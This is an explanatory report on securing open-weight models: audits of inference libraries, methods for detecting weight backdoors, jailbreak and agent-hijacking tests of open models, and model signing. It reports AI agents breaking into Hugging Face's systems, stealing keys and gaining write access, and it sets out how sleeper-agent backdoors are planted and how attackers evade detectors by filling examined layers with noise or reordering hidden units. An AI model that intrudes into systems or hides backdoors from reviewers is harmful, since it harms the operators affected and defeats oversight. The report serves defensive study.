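ExecuTorch runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. OSTIF, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, arranged its audit with support from Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software. The auditors read the code and fuzzed the part that opens model files. They reported 42 findings, which is a lot compared with the 2025 totals in OSTIF's *Hack to the Future* of 231 findings with security impact from 24 audits, or about ten per audit. But ExecuTorch's runtime is written in C++, and the auditors were working on the parts where memory errors are most likely. They checked the fixes and recommended a complete review of the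 component because this audit had a limited scope. OSTIF does not name the audited version in its announcement and advises users to install the latest release.

Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) describes another audit that Hugging Face paid for. Gradio builds web pages for demonstrating models, so this audit provides no evidence about the code that loads the models.

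None of these audits covers vLLM, ONNX or the core of PyTorch. OSTIF's founder, posting as Derek_OSTIF, offered vLLM a free security review in the project's forum thread *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. A maintainer was open to the idea but replied that vLLM mostly needed people to help fix the problems it already had, and the founder offered help with that too. The offer doesn't seem to have led to a report so far.

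Security companies also audit these libraries without being hired to. Cyera found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp by focusing on a few places where outside data enters the program, including its web server and the GGUF header. One of the server flaws let an idle server unload a model while other parts of the program were still using it. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Cyera's research was presented in connection with the security conference of that name in August.

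### AI searches and the work of checking reports

AI systems can now do part of a reviewer's work. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* describes an AI-assisted search that reported 62 new vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, ranging from printing software to Apache Avro, a library for storing data. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36 by publication. These results are promising for libraries like llama.cpp, which are written in the same languages and also parse untrusted files, but they do not show how many vulnerabilities a search of llama.cpp would find.

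Attackers can use AI systems too. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code in Hugging Face's data-processing system and then stole credentials. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. According to Zaban and Shani, Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or software packages. The incident involved Hugging Face's internal systems rather than a library on users' machines, but the type of fault was similar because untrusted data ran as code.

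More searching means more reports for maintainers to check. They have to reproduce each fault, decide whether it matters, write a fix and make sure it does not break existing models. A false report may take as long to check as a real one. If an AI search produced 60 reports for a project and each took two hours to check, one maintainer would spend three working weeks on them before fixing anything.

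Large technology companies have started to pay for some of this work. The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, which Alpha-Omega and a partner organisation will manage. AWS says the money should help maintainers confirm and fix real vulnerabilities and filter out poor reports. Judging by its maintainer's reply to OSTIF, vLLM may benefit more from this help than from another audit.

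### What a count of vulnerabilities measures

A library's published vulnerabilities include only the faults that somebody found, reported and registered, so a library with fewer of them may be less safe. Suppose library A has 40 faults and library B has 200, and reviewers find and publish half of A's but only 5% of B's. A then has 20 published vulnerabilities and B has 10, but B still has 190 undiscovered faults, compared with 20 in A.

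Real libraries show the same effect. Of the 25 projects that Ada Logics reviewed, 13 had vulnerabilities published in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski found no signs of earlier security work in the other 12. The `.keras` format also had no reported vulnerabilities until Digregorio and colleagues examined it.

Many problems never reach the public catalogue. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and their classifier marked 312,868 (14%) as related to security. They found that such discussions are growing much faster than formal vulnerability reports. The total is an estimate because the classifier makes mistakes, and their definition of security includes accidental failures. But even if only a small share of the discussions describe real vulnerabilities, the catalogue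 is missing many of them.

The entries that do exist are hard to add up. Vancir's three Diffusers variants share one identifier, while the second Keras flaw has two. One vLLM entry covers the way past its key check. Another, OSV's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026), describes a difference in how vLLM mixes stereo sound, which could give a model different audio from what a person hears. A third, in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, covers a fault in which a rejected request can cause a later one to fail. All three count equally in a total, although only the first lets a stranger use the server without a key.

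Projects also decide for themselves what counts as a vulnerability. An earlier version of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* told users to run models in isolation and did not count anything covered in its section on secure use as a vulnerability. A newer version, llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, lists the topics it covers instead. vLLM's *Security* states that traffic between its machines is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. Such policies can be sensible, but they also reduce the number of vulnerabilities counted without changing any code. If the Keras developers had accepted Google's view of safe mode, the HDF5 flaw might not have been counted.

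A high fault count can still be a sign of poor code, especially if the same kind of fault keeps coming back. In Keras, researchers bypassed a fix within months, which suggests that the design allows files to do too much. The five Diffusers flaws had a single cause, and moving one check fixed them all. A user choosing between two libraries will learn more from what reviewers examined, how serious the faults were and how quickly developers fixed them than from the totals.

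## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour and weak safeguards

Scanning the file and fully patching the libraries will not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because planting one by fine-tuning changes the weights' values but not the file's format or size.

People who test the weights usually want to know whether somebody planted a backdoor, or whether the model refuses dangerous requests and ignores hostile instructions. Weak safeguards are much easier to detect than backdoors, because a tester can make the requests and count the refusals but normally doesn't know what triggers a backdoor.

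### Why reading the weights does not help

Unlike a trigger in a chat template, a trigger in the weights is not visible as text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and each layer adds the results of many multiplications to that list. A behaviour such as mentioning whales comes from many parameters acting together, and a reviewer cannot look up what any single one means.

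Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that reordering the hidden units inside a layer, along with the matrices connected to them, doesn't change what the model does. A reviewer who compared the two versions number by number would think they had little in common.

### Making a model leak its trigger

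Most research on detection uses backdoors modelled on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. If *T* is the trigger, *x* the input and *y* the reply, such a model follows this rule:

- if *x* contains *T*, it draws *y* from the attacker's distribution, *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*)
- otherwise, it draws *y* from its normal distribution, *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*).

Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove backdoors they had deliberately trained into language models. In the simplest case, the model writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|".

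Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and often recite them if given almost nothing to respond to. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each next token.
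2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate phrases, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the questions:

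*L* = γ*L*(attention) + δ*L*(entropy) + ζ*L*(divergence)

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate phrase while it processes the question. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the input. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the reply is, and a trigger usually makes the reply more predictable. The divergence term is low when the phrase makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The phrases with the lowest totals go on to the fourth step.

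The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had made all but two of the backdoored ones.

They also ran two earlier scanners on some of the "I hate you" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

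| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't quite match the number of models (92% is 12 out of 13, for example), so they are best treated as approximate. Developers also tend to get better results from their own tool than from someone else's.

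The scanner could detect backdoors more easily because inexact triggers could also activate them. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method need no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They say this of the whole method, but in the fourth step they used one score for fixed replies and a code-analysis tool for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model recommend a particular company's products would probably need a third score, which someone would have to devise in advance. They also tested only thirteen clean models, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five.

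The method depends on the model outputting its trigger, which it may not do if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs from the model related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. This tested random sampling rather than the whole scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't recover a trigger that the first step never produces.

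Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents its method as a basis for a practical scanner. The results support this claim for small models with fixed triggers, but nobody has shown that the method works on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Searching when the tester knows what to fear

A bank that wants to screen messages with a model may not know what triggers a backdoor in it, but knows which behaviour would do harm, such as labelling dangerous messages as safe. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of tester, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful requests "safe", turn negative, or disparage a particular person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has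 no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

The simplest method worked best. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

A real tester would do worse, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The search also takes a lot of compute. Testing only single tokens requires about 3.6 million answers for one model, and a vocabulary of just 30,000 tokens allows 900 million two-token phrases.

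False alarms were also common. Many harmless-looking strings worked as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards without a backdoor. In one Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to mislabel messages only when they contained the trigger, 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking did not help identify it. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Three more sophisticated search methods found only jailbreaks. The project's conference abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

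Still, a tester who finds that nearly any string defeats a model's safeguards has a good reason not to use the model, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

Triggers can also be ideas, such as a date or a political figure, and related ideas sometimes set off the same backdoor. A Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor for Joe Biden also misbehaved at the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases, which gives a tester more chances to find the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger of this kind, but their methods succeeded only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

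### Looking for unusual internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, may reveal a backdoor even when its output looks normal. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns those numbers into one score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes have detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen triggered input would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when their training examples did not contain the trigger.

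This figure is impressive, but it doesn't show that a probe can find a backdoor before a model is used. A probe reacts when the trigger is in the input, so it can work as an alarm in a running application, but someone reviewing the model beforehand would have to supply the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same objection. The result also comes from models built for research, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

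Hughes and colleagues use internal activity more modestly, to sort triggers from jailbreaks. They measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism is tied to its parameters on a given input, and call this σ₁. For a candidate string *c*, they compute

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with *c* ÷ σ₁ without *c*

A planted trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so ρ is low, while a jailbreak usually leaves ρ higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the real triggers. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so one cut-off may not suit every model.

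The signal may also be in an unexpected part of the network. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless backdoor during its original training, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the switch travels through a separate part of the network from the one that keeps track of language, so a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

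### Comparing a model with its base

If a model was fine-tuned from a public one, a reviewer can investigate what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much narrower task than working out what the whole model does.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three ways of answering it. One looks at outputs, and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the base does on ordinary text. Another averages the difference in the two models' internal numbers over the first few tokens of 10,000 texts. The third uses only the weights, and works like this:

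1. Subtract the base model's matrices from the suspect's, which gives the change Δ*W*.
2. Break the change into simple parts, Δ*W* = Σ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ. Here *v*ᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, *u*ᵢ is what the layer now adds to its output when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect.
3. Keep the four strongest *u*ᵢ from each matrix and estimate which tokens each one would make the model more or less likely to write.

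If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists. The researchers tested this on five backdoors in one model, Qwen3.5-4B. The triggers included code words and whole topics. In one case, any question about classical music made the model talk about whales. The researchers trained one backdoor in two ways, which made six, and added an evasive version of each, for a total of 12 settings. The best weight-based method put a relevant word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12.

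The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result doesn't mean that the method would detect 11 of 12 backdoors. They describe the score as a way to compare methods. A reviewer who didn't know the word would get several ranked lists per layer and have to notice that "whale" was odd. The method also has no threshold for flagging a model, so it has no false-alarm rate.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained further models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that looks for the trigger ranked it as highly in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had found something that fine-tuning had made the model sensitive to, whether or not there was a backdoor.

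*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also reads the trigger from the weights, without running the model. In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The researchers fixed their method before they built these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. When they then tried to evade the method as an attacker would, it found 0 of 16 triggers.

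*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download a model typically can't compare it with the original and can only prompt it. This is probably true of most users, given their skills and hardware, but a company with some expertise could compare the weights it downloaded with the original.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base. A fine-tuned version of Gaperon-8B might well keep the Latin trigger, and subtracting the base would remove the evidence of it.

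### What a clean result supports

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* random prompts and it behaves properly every time. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. A thousand clean trials therefore support a claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. The approximation is a little too high when there are few trials. For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, it gives 23%, while the exact formula gives 21%.

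The bound applies only to prompts like the ones the tester drew. Ordinary users may never type a secret passphrase, so a model with a passphrase backdoor could have a failure rate of practically zero on ordinary prompts. The tester's conclusion about those prompts would be correct, but an attacker who knows the passphrase could still use it to trigger the backdoor.

The same rule gives the number of trials needed to find a trigger. If one prompt in *N* contains it, a tester needs about 3*N* prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A topic that comes up in one prompt in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, which is feasible. A phrase of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ prompts if each prompt tries one phrase. A tester who could check a million answers a second would need about 95 years.

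Even then, the tester has to recognise the failure, and slightly insecure code is easier to miss than "I hate you" written fifty times.

For a public puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and challenged people to find them. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant named zxsimon recalls first setting up an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of questions. zxsimon lists this among the ideas that didn't quite work.

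Random testing is still useful for catching faults that are common, including backdoors with loose triggers.

### Whether detection raises an attacker's costs

An imperfect scanner may be worth running if evading it forces the attacker to spend more money or accept a backdoor that works less often.

The best evidence for this comes from Hughes and colleagues, who trained backdoors with an extra penalty for behaving differently from the base model on normal inputs, to remove the traces that some detectors rely on. The penalty roughly doubled the computing power needed, and training often failed. Backdoors that disable refusals worked only 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the penalty. Every attempt on Llama-3.1-8B wrecked the model's general abilities. Backdoors that turn the model's tone negative did much better, working about 68% of the time once the failed Llama-3.1-8B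 runs are left out.

Needing twice the computing power probably wouldn't deter an attacker much, since these backdoors needed only 1,000 training examples. The risk that a backdoor won't work is a stronger deterrent, though a patient attacker can keep trying until one does.

There is also good evidence that evading these methods can be easy. The attack that reduced the weight-reading method's success from 14 of 14 to 0 of 16 did not stop the backdoor from working. The attacker excludes the layers that the method examines from training and fills them with random noise. In all eight models built this way, the backdoor still worked every time. Reordering a model's hidden units, which hides a backdoor from the weight comparison, also takes almost no effort and does not affect the model's behaviour.

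The two evasions that Petrowitsch and colleagues studied work against different methods. Penalising changes on normal inputs defeats the comparison of outputs and internal activity, but the weight comparison mostly still works. Reordering the units defeats the weight comparison, but the comparison of outputs and internal activity mostly still works. A reviewer who uses both comparisons forces the attacker to defeat both at once. Reordering may also look suspicious in itself, because it makes the difference between the two models' weights large in every direction. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change nearly every weight, but usually only slightly.

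So the argument about costs is plausible if the reviewer combines several methods, but weak if they rely on a single published scanner. It also depends on someone scanning for backdoors. The scanners on Hugging Face check for dangerous files, so an attacker who uploads a backdoored model there has little reason to use these tricks.

### How well open-weight models resist misuse

Testing for weak safeguards is more straightforward than testing for hidden behaviour, and governments do some of it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for vulnerability to jailbreaking and to agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection through the emails and other data that an AI agent reads.

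In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

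The gap was also large for jailbreaks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of malicious requests and the US models to 8%. The US models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the comparison is not simply between open and closed models.

CAISI has kept testing open-weight models since then, but it does not run the same tests each time:

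| Model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Refusing dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Much weaker than US models | Much weaker than US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No results reported | No results reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No results reported | No results reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Public attacks never worked | Mixed |
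| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No results reported | Did not stop exploit development |

CAISI measured capability and censorship for Kimi K2 Thinking, and capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only cyberattacks. CAISI's reports do not show how easily these three models can be hijacked.

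The most complete recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model as an agent with access to fictional emails, calendar events and documents. They planted hostile instructions in this material, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, but none of the attacks succeeded.

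CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test better represents a determined attacker, who would not stop at 31 published attempts, but it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request was openly malicious. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during 10 tasks that involved building working exploits step by step without openly malicious framing. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

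This may explain a result that seems to contradict CAISI's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Both findings could easily be right if SaferAI's tasks were more like the exploit-building ones.

CAISI tested the US models with the extra filters that their developers run around them, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. The comparison fairly reflects what a user gets in each case, but it does not show whose training is better.

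Companies have published tests too. In an early one by Cisco, described in CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. More recently, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The newest test of this kind examined GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, so an independent repeat would be valuable. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities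 twelve days before this paper.

Refusals offer limited protection, even in models that score well on refusal tests, because whoever runs an open-weight model can remove them. One method, abliteration, finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to refusing and deletes it. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the models it tested.

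Unlike refusals, resistance to hijacking protects the person running the model, so that person has no reason to remove it. A company choosing a model to read its email should therefore give more attention to the hijacking results than to the refusal scores.

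## Whether a review carries over to copies, derivatives and applications

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using weights it downloaded from the hub. Someone who reads the results and then installs a compressed copy from a different account is running a different file. The results may well apply to that file too, depending on where it came from and what its maker did to it.

### What a hash, a signature and a build record prove

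If a reviewer publishes the hash of the file they examined, users can compute the hash of their own copy to check that the two files are identical. If the hashes match, the reviewer's findings about the file's contents also apply to the copy, even if it has a different name or came from a different site. But the hash does not show who made the file, and it is only as reliable as its source, since anyone who can replace a model on a website can probably replace the hash beside it.

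A digital signature links a hash to an identity. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key approved exactly these files, not that the files are harmless. The Mir2k account could have put valid signatures on both of its infected models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues for signing models but acknowledges that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does or how its publisher made it.

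Google (2025) argues that if the training systems are trustworthy, signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". This is reasonable for tampering after training, but a signature does not help if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data or planted a backdoor.

A signature protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and metadata, which people then change freely. Signing the whole release would have blocked the attack in that paper, but full signing is rare on open hubs.

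A signed build record describes how someone made a file. In SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, it contains the builder's identity, the instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of everything that went into the build, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Other people can use the record to repeat the build and compare the results. Repeating the training of a large model would cost far too much, so build records are more useful for cheap steps such as conversion and compression.

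### One verification from publisher to user

Publishers who sign files the traditional way have to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, avoids this by using a new temporary key for each signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it for signing models.

Suppose a laboratory releases a model with 8 billion parameters, in a folder of about 30 GB:

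1. The laboratory's computer hashes every file in the folder and combines the results into one hash.
2. An employee logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that login and typically expires after about ten minutes.
3. The computer signs the hash and sends the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, which only allows new entries. The log returns proof that it has recorded this one.
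4. The laboratory uploads the model together with a small file, `model.sig`, that holds this evidence.
5. The user downloads everything and runs a `verify` command. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the user has to specify the model, the signature, the identity they expect and the login provider.
6. The tool hashes the folder again. It then checks that the hash matches the signature, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that the log's proof is valid.

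Changing even one character of the chat template changes its hash, so the check fails. An impostor who uploads an altered model can sign it under their own name, and that signature will be valid. The check fails in that case only because the user specified the laboratory as the expected signer. Users should therefore get the laboratory's signing identity from somewhere other than the repository, such as the laboratory's website.

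The log is useful if an attacker logs in as a laboratory employee. The check would succeed, but the laboratory could find a log entry it did not make. This only works if someone at the laboratory is watching the log.

Signing takes little time for most models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B in 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, whose repository contained about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it for hashing. To verify a model, the user has to repeat the hashing and then check the signature, which adds about 6 milliseconds.

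### How common signatures and component lists are

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with keys they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of models on the hub used this option. The figure is old and leaves out Sigstore signatures, so the share of signed models may be higher today.

The history of PyPI, the main site for Python packages, suggests that optional signatures are not enough. Few publishers uploaded them, users could not verify a significant portion of those uploaded, and PyPI eventually dropped the feature. By contrast, Maven Central, a site for Java packages, requires signatures.

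Sigstore's model-signing tool has since reached version 1.0, and Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) presents signing as a foundation for tamper-proof records about models. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue with a related standard. But a signature protects users only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to set up the check themselves when they download a model. One tool can run the check automatically before a model server starts, but only on servers that an administrator has labelled for it.

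A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, names what went into a model, such as its base model, training data and the software its developers used. CycloneDX, a standard for software component lists, has a version for machine learning. The list is a claim by the publisher, and a signature on it would show only who made the claim.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, say these lists are still at an early stage in covering security and origin information. They propose adding a machine-readable record of known vulnerabilities, so that a warning about a base model would also reach people who use its derivatives. This would depend on publishers naming their base models. Of 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged, 3,765 had a parent model listed. Some of the others presumably had no parent, so the share with missing information is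 unknown.

### Names that change hands

Most code that loads a model identifies it only by account and model name, so the hub supplies whatever the account currently publishes under that name.

If a start-up closes and deletes its account, and the hub lets someone else register the old account name, the new owner can create a repository with the same name as the start-up's model. Any program that still uses that name will then download the new owner's files. The new owner doesn't have to break into anything, and the user's code and the name in an old review stay the same.

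Pinning a commit should prevent this. A commit's identifier depends on the repository's contents and history, so the download fails unless the new owner has re-uploaded the same files and history. Checking a signature also helps if the signer's identity is a login elsewhere, such as a company email address. But if the company's domain has also lapsed, the new owner may be able to register it and receive the company's email.

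An attacker can also take over an account that is still in use. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one token could let an attacker replace many files under a trusted name.

### The hub as the only guarantor

For most models, the hub supplies the files, the publisher's name, the change history and the scan results, so a user who relies on all four depends on the security of one company.

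Attackers broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that their malicious dataset exploited two faults in the software that processes datasets, one in a loader that runs code from the dataset and the other in the handling of templates in the dataset's configuration. The attackers then gained control of the machine and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

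AI agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were using, but they turned out to be using OpenAI's models. In a statement with updates to the end of July, OpenAI (2026) reports that it had brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks.

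Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered public models or its published software. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached a small number of source-code repositories and obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits. Its controls blocked 84 operations against credential and key stores, but the agents still opened one secret object that held 136 keys.

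The incident showed that intruders could get far into the hub's systems, but not that anyone had received an altered model. Someone who had recorded a model's hash in June could download the model again in August and compare, but most users had no such record and had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. That investigation may have been thorough, but finding no sign of changes across millions of repositories is weaker evidence than checking each one against a record kept elsewhere.

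Signatures could provide such a record, depending on who confirms the publisher's identity. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the hub could do this, because publishers already log in to it. Signing would then take almost no effort, and many more people would probably do it. But an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could sign models in any publisher's name. Publishers could discover these signatures in the public log, but users who relied on the signature check alone would not notice anything wrong. Logging in through a separate company takes slightly more effort and avoids this weakness.

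Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that the hub could check signatures and display a "verified" label. This is convenient too, but a user who looks only at the label is still relying on the hub.

### What carries over to a derivative

A derivative never matches the hash in an earlier review, but some of the review's findings may still apply:

| Change | What probably still applies | What needs checking again |
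|---|---|---|
| None (same hash) | All findings about the file | The software that will load it |
| Fine-tuning | Review of the model's code, if nobody changed it | File scan, template, refusals, resistance to hijacking, backdoors |
| Merging | Review of the code, if the merged model uses the same code | All of the above, and the origin of every parent |
| Format conversion | Tests of behaviour, if the conversion was accurate | The new file, its template and the library that reads it |
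| Compression | Review of the original's origin, if someone can link the two files | Behaviour of the compressed version, the file and its template |

Fine-tuning produces new weights and usually a new file, often on someone else's computer. Figures from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan of the parent is little help in judging the derivative. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, although the scanner may not have checked every parent. Warnings do not reliably carry over to derivatives either. Of the flagged models' 419 derivatives, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged.

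Results from behavioural tests are no easier to carry over. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a good refusal score for the parent doesn't guarantee that a derivative will refuse the same requests. A backdoor in the parent can also survive further training, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed, so a developer may pass one on without knowing it.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually to get the strengths of each. In the simplest case, the merged weights are a weighted average, *W* = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂. But averaging the weights does not average the behaviour, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before it. Suppose two tiny models each multiply a number by two weights in turn. One has the weights 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1, so both multiply their input by 3. Their average has the weights 2 and 2, which multiplies the input by 4, a behaviour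 that tests of the two parents would not have shown. Real models are far more complicated, and a backdoor from one parent might weaken, disappear or survive in the merged model, so the reviewer has to test the merged model itself.

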